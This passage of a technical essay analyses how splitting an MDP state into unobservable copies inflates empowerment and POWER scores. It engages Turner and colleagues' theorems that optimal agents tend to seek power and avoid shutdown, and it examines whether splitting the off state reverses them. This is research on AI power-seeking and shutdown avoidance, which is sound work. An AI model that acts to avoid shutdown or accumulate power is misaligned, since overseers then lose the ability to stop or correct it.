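*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) is one of the papers that made this change. Its abstract restricts empowerment to influence the agent's sensors can detect, but its formal definition takes the next state as the output. In slides for a talk with the same title, Jung (2011) is more explicit: "without losing generality we will ignore sensors". *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) also introduces empowerment in terms of what the agent perceives, then computes a capacity that "essentially computes the number of different next states".

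Jung's slides illustrate empowerment with four cases, which together cover the splits of D. Empowerment is zero if all actions lead to the same next state, as in L before the split. It is log m if each of m actions leads to its own next state, as after a chosen split. It is zero again if all actions give the same probabilities over several next states, as after a random split. In the fourth case, each action leads at random to one of several states, but no two actions can lead to the same state. In L, button 1 might lead to D₁, D₂ or D₃, button 2 to the next three copies and button 3 to the last three. Empowerment is then again the maximum, log₂ 3, although the agent can't pick an exact copy.

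So generality is lost when two next states give the same observation and the agent's action affects which one occurs. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, rule this out by assuming that the agent has perfect knowledge of its environment, so that the sensor's state and the world's state are the same. They define empowerment in terms of state transitions only after making this assumption. The assumption fails once D has copies, because the sensor has one reading for "off" and the model has k states for it.

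Many of the standard test worlds meet the condition. In a maze where the sensor reports the agent's position, every cell gives a different reading, so counting cells gives the same result as counting readings. Jung and colleagues use a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger on a five-by-five grid. There are 25 positions for the taxi, five places the passenger can be (including in the taxi) and four possible destinations, which makes 500 states. Somebody with full information about the taxi and passenger could tell all 500 apart, so the calculation is sound. But Jung and colleagues deliberately ignore this structure and number the states from 1 to 500, and a calculation that uses only these numbers would still run without error if nine of them referred to the same situation.

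In continuous worlds, the number of possible labels is unlimited even without a split. Jung and colleagues note that if the dynamics are deterministic, different actions usually lead to slightly different states, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. They add a little random noise to the next state, which can represent limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors. The noise partly replaces the missing sensor because it blurs together states with nearly equal coordinates. It wouldn't reliably merge copies, since a modeller can give two copies arbitrarily distant labels.

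### When the two versions agree

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) states the condition as a lemma for deterministic worlds in which the state and the sensor's settings determine the observation. In these worlds, observation empowerment is at most state empowerment. The two are equal only if the observation map is injective on the end states that the agent uses to achieve the maximum, meaning that no two of those states give the same reading.

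H passes this test because B and C look different, and both versions give H 1 bit. L fails the test after a chosen split because the agent achieves log₂ k bits by using all k copies, even though the sensor reads "off" in every one.

Csaky also uses the chain rule above to prove that state empowerment exceeds observation empowerment by at most the largest uncertainty about the state that can remain once the observation is known. An agent that observes "off" could be in any of nine copies, so the limit is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and the chosen split reaches it. If the observation always identifies the state, the limit is zero and the sensor can safely be left out.

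The random split falls outside the lemma because its dynamics aren't deterministic. Its copies all look the same, yet state and observation empowerment are both 0 bits in L. So leaving out the sensor is harmless if every state looks different, but also if the agent has no influence over which of several identical-looking states it enters.

One can make a random split deterministic by including the outcomes of all the dice rolls in the model's starting conditions, as Csaky does with chance in general. L's score then depends on whether the buttons share a roll, even though the transition probabilities are the same either way. If a single roll picks the copy for every button, all nine buttons lead to the same copy once the roll is fixed, and L scores 0 bits. If each button has its own roll, the nine buttons lead to about six different copies on average, and L has a positive score for almost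 every set of rolls. The agent can't use these extra options because it doesn't know the rolls, so for a random split one should calculate empowerment from the transition probabilities, with the rolls left unknown.

Raw-state empowerment has a legitimate purpose, which is to capture influence the agent can't perceive, such as moving the unseen box on the grid. There is a case for counting this influence because the box really does move.

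A third choice of output, the combined readings of all possible observers, handles both examples. It includes the box's position, which the bystander can see, but not the copy's number, which nobody can see. The drawback is that an agent can no longer calculate its empowerment from just its own sensors and actions, an ability that Klyubin and colleagues regard as one of the measure's main attractions.

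### What recent estimators use

Published work from 2026 uses both kinds of output. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) assume a fully observed MDP and use a future state as the output, a definition they attribute to Klyubin and colleagues. Their input is a "skill", a policy that can react to what happens, and they sample the future state at a random time that depends on the discount rate γ. With probability 1 − γ, the sample is the starting state, which carries no information about the skill. After a chosen split with k = 9, an agent in L would therefore score γ log₂ 9, which is 3.14 bits at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.99 bits in H.

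*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) also assumes full observability and measures the capacity between a skill and a future state. It describes empowerment as the number of behaviours that reliably lead to different terminal states. By this definition, the nine buttons in L count as one behaviour before a chosen split and nine after it.

These definitions are internally consistent. In a fully observed world the agent can read the whole state, so if it can read "D₃", D₃ is not a copy of D₂. The error comes from applying the formula to a model whose labels nobody can read.

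In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) restrict the output by hand. They warn that an agent may otherwise gain empowerment by changing controllable but meaningless variables. They train agents to seek empowerment in large environments. In Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools, they use only the agent's inventory as the output. In an environment with a gripper and three cubes, they use the nine numbers that give the cubes' positions. The agent's policy still receives the full observation, so the restriction changes what counts as an outcome without limiting what the agent can respond to. An output restricted in this way would also leave out the copy's number, unless the designer chose to include it. It also leaves out some visible differences, such as the agent's health and hunger in Crafter, which is a separate decision about what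 matters.

Other recent methods keep an explicit sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also adds noise to the sensor's readings so that the capacity stays finite. If the sensor leaves out J, L scores 0 bits after every split. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) studies an agent that looks for food whose location it doesn't know. The output combines the observable part of the agent's future state with a future observation. The hidden state of the food therefore affects the score only through what the agent might observe, so copies would again add nothing to the score.

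### Agents that read text

Language-model agents usually face the reverse of splitting. Splitting creates several states with the same observation, whereas a text environment can describe one state in many ways. For example, an estimator that counts strings treats "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different outcomes.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tries to avoid counting rewordings of one text as separate outcomes. It defines empowerment over the underlying states, to capture what it calls the agent's true influence, and estimates it from text with a method named EELMA. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. EELMA then learns to predict later embeddings with and without the agent's action as an input, and the difference between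 the two gives the score.

If the environment picks its wording at random, rewording works like a random split. The wording carries no information about the action once the state is known, so it adds nothing to the true score. It can still distort an estimate based on limited data. Suppose we test a random split with k = 9 by pressing each of the nine buttons ten times and counting where the agent ends up. By chance, some buttons will lead to some copies more often than others, so the estimated mutual information will average about 0.6 bits, although the true figure is 0. With a hundred presses of each button, the error falls to about 0.05 bits. An environment with thousands of possible sentences needs far more data.

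Song and colleagues tested this by having a language model paraphrase the observations in two games, a small gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They compared the estimates for each state with reference values calculated without paraphrasing. The typical error of direct counting was 0.302 bits in the gridworld and 0.438 bits in the puzzle. EELMA's typical errors were 0.048 and 0.127 bits, slightly lower than when the wording was fixed. This is good evidence that embeddings can merge rewordings, at least in small games where the true states are known.

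EELMA measures how much information the agent's actual actions carry, which Song and colleagues call effective empowerment, whereas the other measures here take a maximum over the agent's possible behaviour. If one applied effective empowerment to state labels after a chosen split of D, an agent that always pressed button 1 would score 0 bits, and one that pressed all nine buttons equally often would score 3.17 bits. The inflation would depend on how the agent acts as well as on the model.

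Song and colleagues found a similar dependence when they compared three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. On airline tasks, the larger models had higher empowerment and did better. On retail tasks, where all three passed only 3–7% of the time, the smaller the model, the higher its empowerment. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands and received many different error messages in return, which EELMA counted as influence. The messages were not rewordings of one another, so the embeddings would not be expected to merge them. They were also visibly different, unlike indistinguishable copies, so even sensor empowerment would count them.

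## What happens to average optimal value when each state draws its own reward?

A chosen split of D into k copies raises the POWER of L from 1/2 to k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 at k = 2, 3/4 at k = 3 and 0.9 at k = 9. The POWER of H stays at 2/3, so L equals H at two copies and exceeds it from three on. The reachable-state count and raw-state empowerment have the same threshold.

Before the split, an agent in L collected R(D) forever, whichever button it pressed. After the split, every copy has its own reward, and the agent presses the button that leads to the highest one. The factor (1 − γ)/γ cancels as before and leaves the mean of the largest of k draws. All k draws fall below x with probability xᵏ, so for every γ

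POWER(L) = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

At γ = 0.99 and k = 9, the average optimal value of L, before normalisation, rises from 50 to 89.6.

Suppose one reward function gives its highest reward to D₄ and another gives it to D₇. The agent presses button 4 under the first and button 7 under the second. Either way it switches off, and nobody could tell which copy it had reached. But each additional copy is another chance of a high reward, so the optimal value averaged over reward functions goes up. Each copy still has POWER 1/2, as D did, because an agent already in one can't affect the reward it gets.

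In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner (2019) explains the same formula with an agent that can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend. The agent gets the best of three draws, so its score is 3/4. An agent in L with three copies of "off" has the same score.

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the paper that defines POWER, gives two limits on the measure. POWER is at its minimum, the mean reward, when the agent has only one possible future, as in L before the split. In a model with n states, no score can exceed the mean of the largest of n reward draws, because an agent can't do better than go straight to its favourite state and stay there. With uniform rewards and six states, that upper limit is 6/7, or about 0.86. At k = 9, L scores 0.9, more than any state could in a six-state model, although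 all the agent can do there is go off.

Because no reward is above 1, the score can't grow without limit the way the count and raw-state empowerment do. The first few copies account for most of the increase. The second adds 1/6 to L's score, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which in L means knowing where each button leads. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can give odd results. Some policy has the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows how to find instead of the optimal one. Their example has five terminal states, two of which each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that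 has learned to reach three of the terminal states scores 3/4, and one that can reach all five scores 5/6.

An agent that learned about L only from experience would never score above 1/2. If it tried all nine buttons in separate runs, it would observe "off" every time. It doesn't sense rewards either, so it couldn't find out which button leads to D₄. Its choice of button therefore couldn't depend on the copies' rewards, and the variant would give L the same score as before the split. The standard definition gives 0.9 because it lets the agent plan with the modeller's labels.

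### When chance picks the copy

A random split leaves L at 1/2. Whatever the agent presses, it can expect the average of the k copies' rewards, and an average of several draws has the same mean as a single draw. (The early version of the theory covered only deterministic models. Turner later extended it to models with chance, which this split requires.)

The score of S does change. With γ near 1, the rooms' own rewards hardly matter, so an agent in S compares what it can expect in the long run on the left with what it can get on the right. Call the average of the copies' rewards A and the larger of R(B) and R(C) M. The agent goes whichever way is better, so POWER(S) approaches the mean of the larger of A and M. M falls below x with probability x². If A has some particular value a, the mean is therefore

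E[max(a, M)] = a · a² + ∫ₐ¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3 + a³/3

The first term covers the cases where M is below a and the agent goes left. The integral covers the rest. It remains to average a³ over the possible values of A. For a single uniform draw, the mean of a³ is 1/4, which gives the original score of 3/4. For the average of two draws it is 3/16, so at k = 2 the score falls to 35/48, or about 0.729. In general, the mean of a³ is (1 + 1/k)/8, and

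POWER(S) → 17/24 + 1/(24k) as γ → 1

At k = 9 this is about 0.713. As k grows, the average of the copies' rewards settles at 1/2, and the score approaches

1/2 · 1/4 + ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of 2x² dx = 1/8 + 7/12 = 17/24

or about 0.708.

POWER(S) falls because averaging narrows the spread of rewards, and an agent with an alternative benefits from spread. Suppose going right is always worth 0.5. If going left is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent goes left when it is worth 1 and right otherwise, and averages 0.75. If going left is always worth 0.5, the agent gets only 0.5, although the mean reward on the left is the same. The agent gains from a high reward on the left and can avoid a low one by going right. One uniform draw exceeds 0.8 a fifth of the time, but the average of nine draws does so less than 1% of the time, so the random split removes most of the cases in which going left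 would have been very good.

The agent is switched off in all nine copies, and an observer in the example world couldn't tell the random split from the chosen split. Yet POWER(S) falls under the random split and rises to (k + 2)/(k + 3), or about 0.917 at k = 9, under the chosen one. The fall would make sense if the copies were nine different fates, because an agent that could once have chosen its fate would then have to accept a lottery. The reachable-state count rises under both splits, so POWER at least distinguishes between the agent and chance picking the copy, but this makes it depend on a choice that has no observable result.

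L's score stays at 1/2 only because the copies are terminal. If the agent could return to L and press again, a random split would raise L's POWER, as it would raise graded reachability.

### How long the agent stays in a copy

The discount rate has little influence on how much splitting D changes average optimal value at L, because the agent enters a copy at the next step and stays there. The rate matters much more if the modeller splits a room the agent only passes through.

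Suppose the way left from S is blocked, and the modeller replaces H with k copies that the agent can choose among. From every copy it can go on to B or C, as before. The agent collects the best of k rewards for one step and then the better of two rewards forever, so the state before H has

POWER = (1 − γ) · k/(k + 1) + γ · 2/3

Without the split, the first term would be (1 − γ)/2. With nine copies, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.69 at γ = 0.9, but only from 0.665 to 0.669 at γ = 0.99. For any number of copies, the gain approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

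This is a special case of a formula that Turner and colleagues prove for deterministic models. The formula applies when, at each step, the states the agent could be in either all lead to the same next states or are all terminal. It gives average optimal value as a weighted average over future steps. The value for step t is the mean of the largest of n reward draws, where n is the number of states the agent could be in at that step, and its weight is (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹. Here the agent has k possible states at the first step and two at every later step.

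If the agent can also go left from S, choosing among copies of H raises POWER(S) by no more than it does when the left is blocked, because the copies improve only one of the two routes. Splitting L in the same way also raises POWER(S) by at most 0.4(1 − γ) at k = 9. If the agent instead enters a random copy of either room, POWER(S) can fall slightly, for the same reason as under a random split of D, but this drop also vanishes as γ approaches 1.

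The relative importance of the two kinds of split reverses when the agent cares only about the near future. As γ approaches 0, only the reward of the next state counts, and POWER(S) approaches the mean of the larger of R(L) and R(H), which is 2/3. Splitting H into nine copies the agent can choose between gives it ten possible next states and raises this limit to 10/11. Splitting D doesn't change the limit, because the agent needs two steps to reach D from S.

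The copies also have less effect on states farther away. Suppose a corridor with no side doors leads to L, and the agent starts ten steps away. Another of Turner and colleagues' results implies that the starting state's score is a weighted average of 1/2 and the POWER of L, with weight γ¹⁰ on L. A chosen split of D with k = 9 raises that score from 0.5 to about 0.64 at γ = 0.9 and 0.86 at γ = 0.99.

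As γ approaches 1, POWER depends on which cycles the agent can reach, meaning loops of states it can repeat forever. A terminal state is a cycle of one. Copies of D add cycles, but copies of L or H don't, because the agent never returns to them. A state that the agent leaves after one step can still matter if the agent keeps returning to it. If each copy of D sent the agent back to L after one step, the agent would spend half its time in the copy with the highest reward. With nine copies, the POWER of L would approach (1/2 + 9/10)/2 = 0.7, up from 0.5 with a single D.

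Unreachable copies don't change average optimal value at any discount rate. Each copy has its own reward, but no policy can collect it, so V∗ doesn't depend on that reward. Adding eight unreachable states raises the highest score possible in a model of that size from 6/7 to 14/15, but it doesn't raise any state's actual score.

The table gives the scores at k = 9, with the limit as γ approaches 1 for S.

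| Model | L | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Chosen split of D | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| Random split of D | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.713 |
| Unreachable copies of D | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Chosen split of L | 0.5 in each copy | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Chosen split of H | 0.5 | 0.667 in each copy | 0.75 |

### The shape of the reward distribution

All these figures assume uniform rewards. Other distributions change the size of the effect, and sometimes by a great deal.

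Suppose each state has reward 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. After a chosen split of D, an agent in L gets 1 unless all k copies have reward 0, so

POWER(L) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p = 0.01, the score is 0.01 before the split, about 0.09 at k = 9 and 0.63 at k = 100. A hundred copies therefore multiply the POWER of L by 63, whereas under uniform rewards they less than double it. If p = 0.99, the score starts at 0.99 and can hardly rise. Splitting matters most when good outcomes are rare, because each extra chance at one is then valuable.

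This case falls outside the early definition of POWER, which required a continuous distribution. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) allows any distribution over reward functions in which rewards are bounded. With bounded rewards, the best copy's reward approaches the highest possible reward as k grows, so the total rise in L can't exceed the difference between the highest possible reward and the mean. Without a bound, the rise could be unlimited. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no maximum, the best of nine draws averages about 2.83, and the average keeps growing as the modeller adds copies.

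Turner's *Seeking Power* essay uses a distribution that favours high rewards. A reward falls below x with probability x², so a single draw has the same distribution as the larger of two uniform draws. L then starts at 2/3, below H's 4/5, and rises to 18/19, or about 0.95, at k = 9. The gain is about 0.28, compared with 0.4 under uniform rewards.

In all these cases, L scores higher than H from k = 3 on, as long as the draws can differ. This is because an agent in L gets the best of k draws, while an agent in H gets the best of two from the same distribution. Changing the common distribution can make the error smaller, but it can't restore the original order of the two rooms.

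The effect of a random split is less predictable because it depends on how rewards are distributed. If rewards are 0 or 1, the split doesn't lower the POWER of S in the limit as γ approaches 1. When B or C has reward 1, the agent goes right, and no copy could be better. When both have reward 0, the agent loses nothing by going left, and its expected reward under the random split is p, the same as from D alone. Averaging over the copies lowers POWER only if the best reward on the right can lie strictly between the rewards of different copies, as it can when rewards are uniformly distributed.

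### When all the copies share one draw

Turner and colleagues didn't choose independent rewards as a realistic description of goals. In their 2019 paper, they explain that they could not prove much of interest without assuming that rewards are distributed identically across states, because a suitably tailored distribution could make almost any behaviour look generally useful. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* likewise calls the independent case a starting point for basic theory. According to a 2021 note, later versions of the theorems no longer require independence. In 2023 Turner called the essay correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. That criticism concerns predictions about trained AI systems and doesn't affect the calculations of POWER, though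 these are only as informative as the goals they average over.

In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues study an assistant that has to act before it knows the true reward function, which a human knows and will reveal later. They prove that the assistant's best plan balances the average reward it can collect while it waits against its discounted POWER when the human reveals the function. If the rewards of all states are independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same average reward, so only the discounted POWER affects which plan is best.

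Suppose the human will reveal the goal just after the assistant enters a room. Before any split, the assistant should go right, because H has POWER 2/3 and L has 1/2. After a chosen split of D with k = 9, it should go left, because L now has POWER 0.9, even though the assistant can only turn itself off there. This is good advice if the human may turn out to want D₄ rather than D₇, but it would be strange to plan for such a wish, because no human could ever check which of the two they had got.

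The alternative is to draw one reward for being off and give it to every copy. Each copy's reward is still uniform with mean 1/2, but all k rewards are equal. L then has POWER 1/2 under a chosen split and stays at 1/2 under a random split, because the best and the average of k equal rewards are both that same reward. S still approaches 3/4 under a random split. If the copies of H share one reward, the agent gains nothing by choosing among them on the way to B or C.

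The result holds for every discount rate and every distribution of the shared reward. If copies always have equal rewards, the agent's total depends only on which group of copies it is in at each step. True copies have the same probabilities of moving into each group, so the agent can obtain the same totals as in the original model. V∗ is therefore unchanged for each reward function, and so is its average. A shared draw in effect restores bisimulation's condition on rewards, which the definition of copies had to leave out.

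Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* provides an argument for the shared draw, though not in those terms. Turner argues that claiming one state is secretly many implies that one could, at least in theory, specify reward functions that distinguish between them. If that were true of the "game over" state in Pac-Man, most optimal policies would let the player die at once. Reward functions that depend only on observations can't distinguish between the copies of D, so giving each copy an independent reward requires a function that takes the modeller's labels as input.

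A shared draw conflicts with a common way of modelling ignorance about goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents a randomly generated goal by a probability distribution over utility functions, which assign a number to each final outcome. Tarsney argues that because nothing is known about the goal, the distribution should be symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. The distribution should also not rule out any region of possible utility functions in advance.

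A shared draw violates both conditions when applied to the labels. For example, suppose a reward function gives 0.8 to all nine copies of D and 0.3 to B. Swapping the rewards of D₃ and B would leave D₃ with 0.3 and the other eight copies with 0.8, which is impossible if the copies share a draw. With independent draws, both functions are possible and equally likely.

The conflict disappears if one counts outcomes instead of labels. The example world has three final outcomes: being off, being in B and being in C. Independent uniform rewards for these three satisfy both of Tarsney's conditions, and giving each copy of D the reward for being off produces the shared draw. One therefore can't use symmetry to choose a distribution before deciding whether the nine labels stand for nine outcomes or one. The principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there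 is no reason to favour any of them, has a similar difficulty known to philosophers, because the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises the same issue with a different example. Thorstad imagines replacing a shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, in some of which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave the network. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise the states as similar and value them similarly, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. If the states were true copies, the agent would value them equally, so they would all share one reward draw. But Dreamland's states need not be true copies, so an agent could reasonably value some a little more than others. Its rewards would then lie between one shared draw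 and fully separate draws.

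## Can splitting make shutdown look like the powerful choice?

It can, if each copy of the off state draws its own reward. With γ near 1, the rooms' rewards hardly matter, so an agent in S heads for whichever terminal state has the highest reward. After a chosen split of D there are k + 2 terminal states: the k copies, B and C. Their rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and going left is optimal with probability

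k/(k + 2)

Switching itself off is the agent's best choice for a third of goals before the split, half at k = 2, about 82% at k = 9 and 99.9998% at a million copies.

Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability as the probability, over a distribution of reward functions, that some optimal policy takes it. Unlike POWER, it depends only on which action is best, not on how much better it is. They use it to support their main warning about AI, that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown because a model often represents shutdown as one terminal state among many places the agent could end up.

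Turner reports that several people objected to this conclusion. In Turner's example, an agent can go down to one terminal state or right towards three others, so with γ near 1 going right is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. The objection is that the lower state might really be a million states that look alike. Going down would then be optimal with probability 1,000,000/1,000,003, and a theorem about what is optimal for most goals would depend on how someone drew the diagram.

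The objection works only when a terminal state is split and the agent can choose which copy it reaches. If D is split into k copies and one is picked at random, going left is worth the average A of the copies' rewards. With uniform rewards, B and C are both worth less than A with probability A², which has mean 1/4 + 1/(12k). The optimality probability of going left therefore drops from 1/3 to about 0.26 at k = 9, and approaches 1/4 as k grows. It stays at 1/3 if the added copies are unreachable, or if L or H is split in any way and γ is close enough to 1.

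### How the theorems count reward functions

The theorems start from any reward function and count the results of reassigning its rewards among the states. They don't assume uniform rewards, or even a random reward function.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. This has the same structure as the example world, with D as death and B and C as the two fruits. Suppose the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the 10 in two of the six possible orders and a fruit has it in the other four, so staying alive is optimal in two thirds of the cases.

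The set of all rearrangements of a reward function is its orbit. Turner and colleagues count an action as optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. Going right meets this condition. If a rearrangement favours going left, D must have the highest terminal reward, so swapping the rewards of D and B produces a rearrangement that favours going right. Different left-favouring rearrangements produce different right-favouring ones, so at least as many rearrangements favour right as left.

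Their general theorem applies to agents that care only about long-run average reward. If one set of possible end states contains a relabelled copy of another (a set with the same structure, not an indistinguishable state), and the two sets don't overlap with the remaining end states, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. Before the split, {B, C} contains a relabelled copy of {D}.

After a chosen split with k = 3, the theorem favours going left. Swapping the reward of B with that of D₁, and the reward of C with that of D₂, makes every rearrangement that favoured going right favour going left. The theorem holds for both models, but its conclusions are opposite because it takes the list of states as given.

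A corollary relevant to shutdown is that agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any particular terminal state, provided they have others to choose from. This remains true after the split, since at k = 9 only 1 in 11 reward functions makes D₃ the best place to end up. But 9 in 11 make one of the nine copies best, and the agent is off in all of them. The corollary therefore implies a tendency to avoid shutdown only if we assume that shutdown is a single state, or at least that its states are outnumbered.

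Turner and colleagues also conjectured that larger differences in the number of options would produce stronger tendencies. For example, if one direction offered 500 times as many options as another, it should be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved a version of this. If one set contains n relabelled copies of another, at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set, so its share is at least n/(n + 1).

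Before the split, the example world has two end states on the right and one on the left, so n = 2 and going right is favoured in at least 2/3 of the orbit. After D, the off state, is split into a thousand copies, the left contains 500 relabelled copies of the pair B and C, and going left is favoured by at least 500 to 1. Once the off state has been split, then, a stronger theorem about avoiding shutdown also gives a stronger result about seeking it.

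Turner and Tadepalli show that much the same holds for agents that don't optimise. An agent also tends to choose an outcome from the larger set if it accepts any outcome above some threshold, takes the best of a few randomly selected outcomes, picks an outcome at random and then goes there, or even minimises its reward. They compare picking a random outcome to driving to a random destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. In the example world, an agent that moved at random would go left half the time however many copies there were, but an agent that picked a random label and went to it would go left with probability k/(k + 2).

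### The exchange about who decides

Turner once accepted the million-states objection but came to think it was wrong, arguing that the MDP is fixed by the task's dynamics together with how engineers encode the agent's observations and actions (its interface).

Turner applies this to a Pac-Man player about to run into the red ghost. Turner says the resulting "game over" state is not really 5 googolplex states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and that one can check this by looking at the encoding. Anyone who proposes a different MDP must either disagree about how the game works or expect engineers to give the agent a different interface.

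In the reply, Turner concedes that if reward functions could tell that many variants apart, optimal policies would tend to let the player die at once. He accepts the objectors' mathematics and disputes only whether the million states exist.

But Pac-Man can end in more than one way. Turner and colleagues model "game over" as a screen that shows the final configuration, so dying now and dying later can produce different screens. These count as different states because a player can tell them apart. An agent that runs into the nearest ghost reaches only one of these endings, while an agent that escapes can still reach thousands of others.

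Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, accepted that the interface determines the model but argued that choosing the interface is itself subjective. An engineer could encode the same situation with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Going right would then no longer give the agent more options. In the example world, the equivalent is to merge B and C, which raises the optimality probability of going left from 1/3 to 1/2 without adding anything to D. Shimi thought practical considerations would limit such choices, because a model with very few states leaves out differences the agent needs to perform well, while needless states make the model harder to use. Most reasonable compromises might therefore give similar results.

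Turner replied that the encoding need not be unique. To predict how agents will behave, one can consider the encodings that engineers might use, decide which goals the agent is likely to have under each, and work out what the theorems imply. Turner found it plausible that the choice of encoding would matter little in practice, but did not claim to have shown it. Shimi also worried that one would have to run an optimal agent to test the 5-googolplex claim, which could be dangerous if the agent did seek power. Turner answered that one can check the claim using only the encodings and the dynamics.

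This works well for predicting a particular agent's behaviour. But nobody has designed an interface for a person or a company, so a modeller who starts with one of these instead of a machine still has to choose the states, and a measure of control can still depend on that choice.

A commenter named Ofer had attributed the problem to the reward distribution. In Ofer's example, the state includes a log of the agent's actions that nothing reads. If a reward is drawn separately for each state, POWER is then equal in every state. Ofer concluded that the distribution must be chosen well, or arbitrary details of the state graph will determine the scores.

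Turner agreed with the calculation, and also agreed that most reward functions over the enlarged list of states would favour no particular action. But if one carries over the distribution from the original model, none of its reward functions depends on the log, so every action keeps its old optimality probability and a tendency to avoid shutdown survives. Turner added that the goals people want to give an agent have considerable structure and are not arbitrary preferences over every detail of its history.

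If the reward distribution from the six-state model is carried over to D, all the copies share one reward, and going left is optimal with probability 1/3 for every k. Turner's reply removes the extra labels and Ofer's requirement makes rewards ignore them, so both give the same answer for true copies. The two approaches differ if an engineer gives the agent an interface full of irrelevant detail. Turner's argument then implies that the extra states belong in the model, and the answer depends on the reward distribution.

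### Mixing shared and separate rewards

How sure does one have to be that the copies share a reward? Suppose that with probability q all k copies of D have one shared reward, and otherwise each draws its own. All rewards are uniform on 0 to 1, as before. The POWER of L is then a weighted average of its values in the two cases:

POWER(L) = q · 1/2 + (1 − q) · k/(k + 1)

As k grows without limit, this approaches 1 − q/2. H's POWER is still 2/3, so in the limit L scores higher than H only if q is below 2/3.

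The optimality probability of going left, with γ near 1, is likewise

q · 1/3 + (1 − q) · k/(k + 2)

which approaches 1 − 2q/3. This is above 1/2, so that going left is optimal more often than not, only if q is below 3/4.

| q | POWER of L, k = 9 | POWER of L, unlimited k | Left optimal, k = 9 | Left optimal, unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
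| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With fewer copies, a lower q is enough to keep the original order. At k = 9 the thresholds are about 0.58 for POWER and 0.66 for optimality probability, and at k = 3 they are 0.33 and 0.375. If someone is 90% confident that the copies share a reward (q = 0.9), even 5 googolplex copies won't change the order of the two rooms, though the scores will still change. At this q, unlimited splitting raises the optimality probability of going left from 0.33 to 0.40.

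The measures disagree between the two limiting thresholds. At q = 0.7 with unlimited copies, H has slightly more POWER than L, but going left is optimal 53% of the time. Going left is almost always better when the copies draw separate rewards, while going right is better two times out of three when they share one. H has slightly more POWER because, on average, going right is better by a larger margin when it is the better choice than going left is when left is better.

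Turner and colleagues give an example in which POWER and optimality probability disagree without any copies. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions. They explain that POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, while optimality probability behaves more like a median.

Giving the copies a shared reward also cancels the effect of splitting only for agents that look for the best outcome. Under Boltzmann choice, another decision rule that Turner and Tadepalli study, the agent picks each outcome with a probability that rises with its reward. If B, C and all nine copies of D have the same reward, an agent that applies this rule to the labels picks each of the eleven equally often, so it ends up off with probability 9/11 instead of 1/3. Preventing this requires merging the copies before the agent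 chooses.

### What would make a shared reward likely?

For true copies, the strongest reason is that rewards usually depend on something observable, such as a camera image, in which case q = 1.

Turner and Tadepalli's longest example uses observations in this way. They consider reward functions for the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge* that assign a number to each possible screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, so most of these reward functions favour leaving. Adding hidden copies would not change this result, because copies of a game state produce the same screen.

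But visible differences still count even when they are unimportant. Some of the extra screens differ only in the player's score or the arrangement of collected items. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider rewards that depend only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds, so all screens with the same items share a reward. For an agent that can explore the first room and three others, they describe only four inventories: nothing, a key, a sword, or both. The case for leaving now depends on whether the agent can get a different kind of item outside, rather than on the number of screens.

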